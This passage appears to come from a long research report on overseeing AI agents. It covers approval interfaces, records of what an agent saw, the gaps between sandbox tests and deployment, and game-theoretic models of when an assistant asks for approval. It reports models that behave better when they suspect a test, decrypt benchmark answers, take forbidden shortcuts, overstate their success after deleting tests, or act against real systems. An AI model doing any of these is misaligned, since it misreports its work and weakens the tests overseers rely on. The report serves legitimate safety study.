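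Hossain and colleagues tested whether more information helps. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's rules. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces.

| What the interface showed | Forbidden requests approved | Permitted requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
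| Exact details, the user's rules and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant history linked to the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Linking the history to the action may have helped further, but the study was too small to establish this. After statistical adjustment, participants approved forbidden requests 7.9 percentage points less often with the linked version than with the log (95% interval from 19.7 points less to 3.8 points more). When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants with either interface approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests.

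The user study also assumed that the linked version described each action's consequences correctly. In a separate test, the software that produces those descriptions detected 89.2% of 120 violations by itself, so a real user would sometimes see no sign of a problem.

### How well people review agents' actions

Repeated requests seem to wear down people's attention, an effect Anthropic calls "approval fatigue". Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are for routine commands, so that rate doesn't prove carelessness. To measure attention more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after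 50 or more requests.

Anthropic had an interest in these results, which it used to support its decision to replace most requests with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. Even so, a 13.6% rejection rate for an obviously dangerous command is very low.

Reviewers' habits may also change over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code submitted by AI agents to public software projects. They approved 27.9% of the agents' submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months. Yu and colleagues suspect that reviewers became less attentive, but they did not measure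 the quality of the agents' code. If it improved, approving more of it may have been reasonable.

Asking people to approve fewer actions does not necessarily make them more careful. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed every action approved 40% of these out-of-scope actions. Another group first set rules to allow, forbid or ask about each kind of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This group received an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. Yan recruited part of this group later, which weakens the comparison.

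Some of those approvals may have been sensible. Of the participants who reviewed everything, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but 35% let it read the user's bank transactions.

Trust in automation also hinders oversight. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised. Beforehand, 97% said they at least moderately trusted AI to do tasks correctly, and 76% said they often checked its work. Yet only 8.6% of those who saw a one-time warning reported anything unusual or were unsure, compared with 25% of those interrupted by an alert. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so the alert's benefit is less certain than the low rate of detection.

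A reasonable-looking process can also give overseers false confidence. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people different summaries of finished tasks. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the steps looked sensible. In a third study, also with 12 people, a new interface helped participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident than people using the old interface. These groups are too small to give precise rates.

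*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people checking code. They ran tests and inspected the output, but often did not produce the evidence that would have revealed the defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, participants supervised agents live through a split screen, with the agent's written plan on one side and the browser on the other. Eight said they switched back and forth between the two and often missed actions as the page changed. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent made its choices.

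### Tying an approval to what the person saw

Digital signatures offer a model for better approvals. To sign a contract, software computes a digest, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the digest with the person's private key. The person can't tell what the contract says from its digest, so they rely on the screen. If the screen shows one contract while the software signs another, the signature is valid, but the person never agreed to the contract it covers. "What you see is what you sign" is the requirement that the software sign the same contract the screen shows.

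*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) proposes a design for approving agents' actions that draws on European payment rules, which require a bank's approval code to be valid only for the amount and payee the customer saw. The agent sends its proposed action to a separate system that it can't control. That system generates the approval screen from the action itself, so a compromised agent can't substitute a misleading description. The user's phone signs a digest of the action, and the system carries out only the action it has stored. If the agent tries to change the amount or recipient afterwards, the approval no longer applies.

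The design works best when the action itself includes the details, such as a payment of $34.99 to a named shop. A browser agent's action may be only "click ref_12", so signing it wouldn't commit the user to a particular price. For a purchase, the approval therefore also has to cover the page around the button, including the product, the total and the delivery date. If any of these changes before the click, the harness should request a new approval.

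Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that a person can approve a harmful action even when the screen describes it truthfully. They tested their design with simulated approvers and language models, not people.

### A record of the kettle purchase

To find out later what the agent saw, an overseer needs a record of the server's exact response at each step, including anything that scripts loaded afterwards. The overseer also needs the processed input that the harness passed to the model, including tool descriptions, and a screenshot showing roughly what a person would have seen at the same moment. Each record needs the time and the visitor's identity, because a site may change its page or serve different versions to different visitors.

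A screenshot alone is not enough for an overseer to check an agent's work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had to replace some of Magentic-UI's screenshots because the software had captured them before the page loaded or had cited text further down the page, outside the screenshot.

Suppose the agent visits the ordinary page for the $34.99 kettle, where the $6 handling fee is listed near the bottom. The user's limit is again $40. The table summarises what the harness might store at two steps.

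| | Step 6: choosing the kettle | Step 14: requesting approval |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Tuesday, 10:31:52 | Tuesday, 10:33:20 |
| Visitor identity | Signed agent, data-centre address, not logged in | Same agent and address, logged in as the user |
| Server's response | Product page with price of $34.99 and fee of $6 | Checkout page with total of $40.99 |
| Input to the model | Accessibility tree of the visible window, with the price but no fee | Accessibility tree of the whole page, with total of $40.99 |
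| Screenshot | Top of the product page, with the price but no fee | Order form, with total of $40.99 |
| Proposed action | Click "Add to cart" | Click "Place order" |
| Approval | Not required | User rejects the order |

The record for step 6 suggests that the model never received the fee, because the harness passed on only the visible part of the page the server sent. A user who sees the total of $40.99 might instead conclude that the agent ignored the budget when it chose the kettle. The developer could get the fee to the model by changing the harness's settings or having the agent scroll down before choosing.

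If the model's input had included the fee, the agent would have had the information to reject the kettle and chosen it anyway. If the server's response had lacked the fee, the overseer would need to find out whether the shop had omitted it for everyone or only for this agent. There is a separate problem at step 14, where the agent had the $40.99 total and still asked to place the order. The overseer would notice this more easily if the approval request included the user's $40 limit.

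The harness can also save a digest of each file and include the digests in the approval. If someone later replaced the product page with a version without the fee, its digest would no longer match the one in the approval.

### Storage, privacy and the reviewer's time

Complete records take up space. If one step's files come to 1 megabyte, a 60-step errand takes up 60 megabytes, and a company that handles 10,000 such errands a day adds 600 gigabytes of records. The company could save space by storing identical files only once and by deleting records after the period for returns and complaints. Keeping only the checkout step would save more space but lose step 6, where the kettle problem began.

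The records may also contain sensitive data, such as home addresses, private messages and login cookies that a thief could use to enter the user's account. An operator can remove these secrets before storage, note what it removed, encrypt the rest and restrict who can open it. After the removal, the stored response is no longer an exact copy, so the digest has to cover the edited version. Detailed logging is practical, at least in research. The platform Li and colleagues built for *Are You Sure?* recorded the conversation, the user's actions in the interface, the model's traces and background events.

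Few reviewers could read all this material. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people shown the full log took more than twice as long as those shown a short description, and reported a much heavier workload. A better interface would briefly state the action and its consequences, link each claim to the stored evidence, and interrupt the reviewer only for actions that are costly or hard to undo. Software could check the rest for discrepancies, such as a fee that appears in the server's response but not in the model's input.

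An organisation can also test whether its reviewers are paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject requests. It suggests planting incorrect requests that the system will block even if someone approves them. For example, a shop's staff might receive test orders with the wrong delivery address. If they routinely approve them, the approval step provides little protection.

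A faithful record shows what the agent received, but not whether it was true. If the product page promises delivery on Thursday and the kettle arrives on Monday, the record can show that the agent relied on the shop's promise, but not whether the shop knew the promise was false or whether other customers saw the same date. The record's reliability also depends on whoever keeps it. An operator that sends digests of the stored files to an independent party at the time of purchase can later show that nobody changed the files, though this does not prove that it stored everything the model received.

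## Test environments that differ from deployment

Overseers create some observation gaps themselves when they watch an agent in a sandbox and infer how it will act in deployment, where the users, data and money are real.

Suppose a developer runs a shopping agent 1,000 times in a copy of a shop, and the agent never exceeds the user's budget. It could still overspend for real customers. The copy may lack whatever causes the mistake, such as a handling fee that appears only at checkout, or the agent may recognise the copy as a test and check prices more carefully than it would for a real order. Adding the fee to the copy would expose the first problem but not the second.

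### What a sandbox leaves out

The table gives examples of how a test of the kettle errand might differ from a real purchase.

| | In the sandbox | In deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A few dozen invented products with tidy descriptions | Thousands of listings, some with errors or outdated prices |
| Tools | A simulated payment system that always works | A payment system that sometimes stalls halfway |
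| Permissions | A test account with a fake card | The user's own account, saved cards and perhaps email |
| History | An empty cart and a new conversation | Past orders and an errand the user has already started |
| Other people | Nobody, or a model playing the user | Users who change their minds, sellers and reviewers |
| Consequences | None, because the developer resets the shop | The user pays and the shop sends a kettle |

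A test cannot show how an agent handles something the test does not contain. If the test account has no email, the agent can't forward a receipt to the wrong person. If every run starts with an empty cart, the developer will not learn whether the agent would also buy a toaster the user left in the cart last week.

Deployment also varies from one place to another. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public dataset and the rest from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce. An AI judge looked for agents that overstated their success, such as one that claimed to have converted a set of tests after deleting one it could not convert. The judge found severe cases in 1.8% of the public sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's. Differences in the models, tasks or users could explain the gap. A sandbox that perfectly reproduced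 one group of sessions would still have given a misleading rate for the other.

### Suspecting a test, detecting it and acting differently

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. Researchers use the term for several measurements that can give very different results for the same model.

The easiest sign that a model suspects a test to count is voiced suspicion, when the model writes in its reasoning or answer that the situation may be a test. This misses suspicion the model doesn't write down. It also doesn't establish that the model can tell tests from real use. An agent that wrote "this may be a test" on every task would voice suspicion in 100% of tests but be wrong every time it was in real use. To measure detection, researchers have to check both tests and real use.

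Even an agent that correctly detects a test may not change its behaviour. It might note that a shop is fake and stay within the budget, as it would have done anyway. To show an effect, researchers need evidence that the agent would have acted differently if it had not suspected a test.

Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a document on the model's abilities and risks, that Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to voice suspicion that it was being tested. Its internal activity appeared "largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage". The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

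A model that correctly detects a test can also undermine it when the test has nothing to do with safety. BrowseComp measures how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. A correct answer obtained this way is weak evidence of how well the model searches.

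### How often models suspect a test

Evaluation awareness was already affecting what developers published in 2025. Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5 in three extreme scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail or worse, but withheld the full results. The model had often said it suspected a test in all three scenarios, and Anthropic did not trust the results to show how it would behave in real situations of that kind, according to the passage Willison (2025) quotes.

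A model can come to suspect that it is being tested without any training on safety tests. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied a stage of o3's training that was meant to improve its abilities. They measured how often the model voiced awareness of being in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. During this stage, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests and stayed at zero on tests of ability. The researchers also found an increase in metagaming, their broader term for any reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the scenario.

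Figures for later models have both risen and fallen. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found voiced awareness of alignment tests in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol. A fall like this is hard to interpret. In an OpenAI test that tempts a model to falsify logs, o3's metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of capability training and release, while its misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether o3 had become better behaved for the right reasons or had only stopped writing such thoughts down.

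A rise in comments about testing can also be ambiguous. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, reports that the model made about 30% more of these comments than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more frequent refusals and a change in how the model worded them, and less to a change in how it reasoned about tests.

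*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, found that several leading Chinese models also adjusted their behaviour when they recognised a test. The laboratory gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for evaluation awareness.

Anthropic used a more demanding measure for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity to examine each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence linked the model's awareness of a test to a particular choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for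 Opus 5.

The 43% counts only awareness with a visible link to a choice, so it is not the share of tests that Mythos 5.2 recognised. It also does not measure whether awareness made the choices better or worse. The main complaint in cheema's post is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect.

Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's tests, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation 96% of the time.

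OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But OpenAI's system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports more signs that the new model detected when it was being evaluated. If one model detects tests more often than another, equal scores are weak evidence that the two will behave equally well in deployment.

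These percentages cannot be ranked across laboratories because they come from different tests. Some count a model's written remarks, while others count internal signs or a judge's opinion of what influenced a choice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

### Whether suspicion changes what models do

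Comparing runs where a model voices suspicion with runs where it doesn't is a poor way to measure how suspicion affects its behavior. The clearest suspicions tend to arise in the most extreme scenarios, where the model might behave differently anyway. Researchers get better evidence by adding or removing the suspicion while keeping the scenario the same, a method described in a later section.

Apollo's experiments suggest that models can look safer than they are when they suspect they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and decreased when they added it.

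*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment that found a large effect in a newer model. The experiment used a honeypot, a scenario that tests whether a model will misbehave when given the opportunity. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but the rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same sentence had little effect on Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

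Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the experiment is relevant to the effect that Anthropic's system card leaves unclear. However, it covers only one scenario and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the work "very tentative". For comparison, peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary coding task that had exploitable flaws but was not designed as a trap, and the model exploited the flaws.

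OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared tests with real use on long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations, so a developer who relied on these tests would have overestimated the risk.

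The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this gap, which was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. In a follow-up experiment, telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong one lowered it.

A shopping agent might see a notice that orders over $40 need the user's approval. If the agent assumes the test measures whether it can complete a purchase, it may ignore the notice to get a better score, even though it might have asked a real customer for approval. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe the same kind of error, in which a model correctly identifies an alignment test but wrongly concludes it should follow every instruction, including dangerous ones.

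This may also reconcile OpenAI's result with the one for Fable 5.2. The sentence that reduced Fable's shortcuts announced a test and described it as measuring the agent's behaviour, which comes close to telling the model the test's purpose. The two experiments also used different models and tasks, so this explanation remains a guess.

### How much misbehaviour a test can miss

A simple formula shows how recognition affects a test's result. Let f be the fraction of test runs in which the agent recognises the test. The rate of misbehaviour that the overseer observes is then a mixture of two rates:

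observed rate = f × rate when recognised + (1 − f) × rate when not recognised.

Suppose an agent recognises the test in 90% of runs, so f = 0.9. It never goes over budget in those runs, but it does so in 10% of the others. The overseer observes

0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 10% = 1%.

The test shows a rate of 1%, but the rate in deployment could be 10%, because the agent would have no test to recognise.

The step from 1% to 10% depends on several assumptions:

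- The agent never mistakes a real task for a test. If it did so in a tenth of real tasks and behaved perfectly in those, the rate in deployment would be 9%.
- The runs in which the agent missed the signs of a test are typical of deployment. They may instead be the most ordinary runs, with the fewest temptations.
- The sandbox contains the same mix of situations as deployment, so none of the differences in the earlier table affects the rate.
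- Each run falls clearly on one side. In practice, a model may consider a test possible but unlikely and behave only slightly better as a result.

Some evidence supports the first assumption. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies in a sample of real use, and in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal coding work. These figures include only metagaming that the models wrote down.

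Overseers seldom know separately how often an agent misbehaves in tests it recognises and in tests it doesn't, but they can calculate the worst case. If the agent never misbehaves in tests it recognises, its rate in the others is the observed rate divided by (1 − f), where f is the fraction of tests it recognises. For an observed rate of 1%, that gives 2% when f is 0.5, 10% when f is 0.9, and 100% when f is 0.99. A low observed rate therefore provides very little reassurance about an agent that recognises nearly every test. The true rate may still be low, since recognition may not affect the agent's behaviour at all.

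Tests can also overstate the rate of errors in deployment. If the agent went over budget in 10% of the runs it recognised as tests and in none of the others, the measured rate would be 9% and the deployment rate would be zero. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest this kind of overstatement, although their models still made some mistakes in real use.

### The Volkswagen precedent

Regulators have faced a similar problem with car emissions tests. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests. According to the agency's notice of violation, the software used signs such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. It ran the emissions controls fully during tests and reduced them on the road, so that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted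 amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board, which did not require knowing how the software recognised a test. Unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers designed to deceive, an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

### Tests built from real use

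AI developers can make tests more like deployment by building them from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then wrote the next reply, and other models checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After OpenAI released the new model, the researchers measured the same behaviour in real conversations to see how accurately the test had predicted it. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

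The method was better at predicting which problems would become more or less common than OpenAI's usual tests, which use real prompts that caused trouble in the past. Among problems whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the new method got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases and the usual tests in 7 of 13. Under the new method, the models also showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests.

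Predicting exact rates was harder. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For GPT-5.4, the researchers also compared them with a simple guess of no change from the previous model. Their method was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was not better on average. It did better where there was a real change to predict, coming closer in 8 of 11 cases.

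The largest prediction error was for a form of cheating that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They then reran GPT-5.4 on conversations from the period when it was deployed, so that any remaining difference had to come from the test environment. They concluded that the environment, including its imitation of tools, caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

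This is a more serious limitation for agents than for chatbots. If a recorded agent clicked on one kettle and the new agent clicks on another, the recording does not contain the next page. A model can invent the missing page, and Williams and colleagues report promising results from simulating tools this way. But an invented page may lack the hidden fee or slow advertisement that would have caused trouble on the real site. The main experiments by Williams and colleagues covered only one reply at a time and left out conversations with attached files, business customers' chats and coding agents.

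Outside researchers usually have no access to a company's conversations. The OpenAI team tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats, and found the predictions weaker but still informative.

Test designers can also use a model to score each scenario for realism, then rewrite or discard those with low scores. This can remove obvious giveaways, such as a shop with five products and no reviews. But the score reflects what the scoring model flags as odd, and the agent may notice something else. A convincing story also doesn't make up for missing permissions or tools. Designers would need to compare the agent's behaviour in the tests with its behaviour in real use, as Williams and colleagues did, to find out whether the scoring helped.

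Realism can be dangerous when a test involves harmful abilities. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a test of hacking skills in which the institute gave agents internet access so that they had the same tools as a real attacker. In a few runs, the agents used that access to act against real systems. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. Such controls protect outsiders, but they may also give an agent more signs that it is in a test.

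Even a sandbox with no visible flaws might not reveal how some agents would behave in real use. In *Plan B for Alignment*, Brazilek and Ornament (2026) discuss a model that behaves well unless it is certain that it is in real use. Removing the signs of a test would not expose such a model, because it would also need convincing evidence of deployment before it misbehaved. They suggest making real use look more like a test, so that the model could never be certain. This is only a proposal, and they acknowledge that nobody has rigorously measured this "deployment awareness". Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no sign of it in the cases of metagaming they confirmed in real use.

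Experts disagree about how much weight staged tests deserve. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 interviews and lists the value of honeypot evidence among the points in dispute. Williams and colleagues still consider traditional tests crucial for rare and severe situations, which seldom appear in a sample of ordinary conversations. Developers can also study real sessions, as Zhang did, instead of inferring behaviour from a test. But by the time they find a problem that way, the agent may already have bought the wrong product for a customer.

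## How different observations change oversight

An overseer who pays close attention can still misjudge an agent if the two receive different information. This produces three kinds of failure.

### Approval, blame and failed reproductions

An overseer may approve a harmful action that looks harmless. For example, the checkout page for a kettle might also enrol the buyer in a descaling service at $15 a month. A careful user would still approve a request that accurately gives only the kettle, its price and its delivery date.

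An overseer may also blame the agent for a reasonable response to false input. If a shop tells the agent that its $29 kettle is out of stock, buying the $39 one is sensible. But a user who later sees the $29 kettle in stock will probably conclude that the agent ignored the price. The developer might then tell the agent to always buy the cheapest listing. That would not correct the false stock notice, and it could make the agent choose worse products from honest shops.

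Finally, a developer may fail to reproduce an incident. They might repeat the request the next day, see the agent buy the $29 kettle from an accurate page, and dismiss the complaint as a fluke. Only a saved copy of the original input would reveal that the agent was shown a false page the first time.

None of this requires mathematics, but formal models are useful for the harder question of what an agent should do when it knows things its overseer doesn't and asking for approval might lead to the wrong decision.

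### When one observation is less informative than another

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition based on David Blackwell's work in the 1950s to compare what two parties observe. Observation A is at most as informative as observation B if someone could generate A from B without knowing the true state of the world. The procedure may involve chance, but it has to work in every state. If nobody could generate B from A in the same way, A is strictly less informative.

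Suppose an agent receives the full text of a product page and the user receives only the first 500 characters. The user's version is less informative because anyone with the full text could produce it by cutting the text off, but nobody could recover the full text from the first 500 characters without already knowing the rest. Noise also makes an observation less informative. If a log gives the right total 90% of the time and a random number otherwise, anyone who has the total could produce an equally unreliable log by replacing the total with a random number 10% of the time.

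A longer observation is not necessarily more informative. A long page that omits a hidden fee is not more informative than a one-line warning about the fee, because nobody could derive the warning from the page. Often neither party's observation is more informative than the other's. For example, an agent may have read the checkout page, while only the user knows that the kitchen has no room for a large kettle.

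### A game in which waiting for approval is not always best

In the original off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), an AI assistant can act, switch itself off, or wait for a human to decide. The assistant and the human want the same outcome, but only the human knows what it is. The assistant has no reason to avoid the off switch, because a rational human who knows everything the assistant knows can only improve the decision.

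Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each side know something that the other doesn't. In their File Deletion Game, a user wants to delete some files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the user knows which. The assistant obtains code that is either legacy, which works only on version 1.0, or modern, which works only on version 2.0. Only the assistant knows which kind it has. All four combinations are equally likely, and both parties receive the same payoff if the code runs:

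| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The −5 represents a crash and the −1 a harmless failure. If the code doesn't run, the payoff is 0.

Suppose the assistant always waits for the user. A user with version 1.0 expects (3 − 5) / 2 = −1 from approving, and so refuses. A user with version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2, and approves. The code runs only on version 2.0, and the average payoff over the four combinations is

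(0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code, while the user follows the same rule as before. Legacy code runs on both versions, for +3 and −1. Modern code runs only on version 2.0, for +5. The average is

(3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 7/4.

Garber and colleagues show that this is the best the pair can do if they can't communicate. The whole gain comes from legacy code on version 1.0, which would have worked, but which the user would have refused because they couldn't rule out a crash. Acting alone makes no difference in the other legacy case, because a user with version 2.0 would have approved the failing code anyway.

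If the assistant can report which kind of code it has, the user approves only the two combinations that work:

(3 + 0 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 2.

The user now makes every decision, and the payoff is higher than under either other arrangement. Garber and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the assistant can report everything it observed, it can always wait for the human without lowering the best possible payoff. Requiring an agent to ask permission can therefore do harm if it doesn't also report what it knows. In this example, the permission rule alone lowers the payoff from 7/4 to 1, and adding the reporting requirement raises it to 2.

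### Why better information can mean fewer requests

It would be natural to expect that an assistant will ask more often as the user becomes better informed. Garber and colleagues disprove this with a second version of the game, which has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two types of code:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
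| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first, the user can see only whether the version number begins with 1 or 2. A user who sees a 1 should refuse, since approval would yield −0.5 on average for type A and −1 for type B. A user who sees a 2 should approve. The assistant does best by always waiting, and the average payoff is (3 + 3) / 6 = 1.

Then the user learns the full version number. The assistant's best plan is now to run type A without asking and to ask about type B. Running type A yields 1 − 2 + 3 = 2 over the three versions. The user refuses type B on version 1.0 and approves it on the other two, which yields 6. The average rises to 8/6, or 4/3, although the assistant asks half as often. If it had continued to ask about everything, the average would have been 7/6.

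The extra digit lets the pair run the code in every case except the crash. This requires the assistant to bypass the user on type A, because a user with version 1.0 would refuse for fear of type B. A full report from the assistant would again remove the conflict. The user would then decide every case, and the average would rise to 10/6.

Limited communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the assistant can make three different observations. If it can't send messages, it always waits for the human. If it can choose between two messages, it waits only after two of the observations, which can be made arbitrarily rare. With three messages, it can report exactly what it observed, and it again always waits. Giving the assistant less information can also make it ask the human less often. In another example, an assistant that can't tell "some" bugs from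 "many" fixes both without asking, while a better-informed one asks about "some".

When the user learns the full version number, the assistant asks less often and the payoff rises. The human may still lose something, because Garber and colleagues caution that a payoff function may not capture everything people want, and some people may value being asked. More information never lowers the best possible payoff for two ideally coordinated players, but it can lower the payoff if the human ignores what the assistant's decision to ask implies. In experiments that Garber and colleagues cite, people often reason about others' choices in roughly this way.

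### Requests that carry no warning

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, shows how this can lead to the first practical failure, a harmful action that looks harmless. A warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item from a high shelf. Its sensors detect that a bracket is about to give way, which the operator on the floor can't see. The retrieval is worth 430 points if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. The operator puts the chance of a problem at 30%, so the expected value is

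0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

Because this is positive, the operator would approve. The operator would refuse only if the risk seemed greater than about 34%. If the operator treats the robot's requests as routine, a request doesn't change the operator's estimate of the risk. The robot can predict the answer, and asking has a downside, so it brings down the stack without asking.

If both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a problem, the operator knows to stop when it asks, however small the risk had seemed. Over repeated rounds, the operator could also learn from accidents or earlier warnings. Tong suggests making requests credible, or rare enough to be informative. By the same reasoning, users of Claude Code learn little from the permission requests they almost always approve, even when one concerns a dangerous command.

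The model is purely theoretical. Its robot can only proceed or ask, but a real agent that knew a shelf was about to collapse could usually stop by itself.

### Why a helpful assistant might hide something

Emmons and colleagues ask whether an assistant that fully shares the user's goals would ever limit what the user sees. In one of their examples, a user requests a list of the ten available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. The assistant knows which versions work with the user's other software, but the user doesn't. The assistant can remove versions from the list but can't send a message. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones, so that whatever the user picks will work. A shopping agent that left out kettles with the wrong plug would be acting similarly.

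Whether this counts as withholding information depends on what the user knows. The shorter list is less informative than the full one if the user doesn't know why versions are missing. But a user who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions can also infer which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that the best outcome sometimes requires individual actions that hide information, but never requires a policy (a complete rule for what to do in each situation) that leaves a user who knows the policy less informed.

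The assistant has no need to hide anything in this way if it can send the user everything it knows. But Emmons and colleagues point out that real messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them, so this remedy is less complete in practice.

Emmons and colleagues identify two other motives for changing what a user sees. An assistant might disguise one choice as another to learn the user's preferences, for example by presenting two similar computers as different types to find out which type the user likes. This motive disappears if the assistant and the user can communicate freely in both directions. An assistant might also simplify information for a user who makes mistakes. Suppose one of two settings is worthless and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary reveals only which setting is better,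 so its reader expects that setting to be worth 4. In a standard model of human error, people choose wrongly more often when the difference in value looks small. With the error rate used in the paper, the average payoff is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

In a simulation of a human choosing among five products, an assistant with no private information could only do harm by hiding some of them. Hiding products became more helpful as the assistant had more information that the human lacked. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, in effect making the choice for the human.

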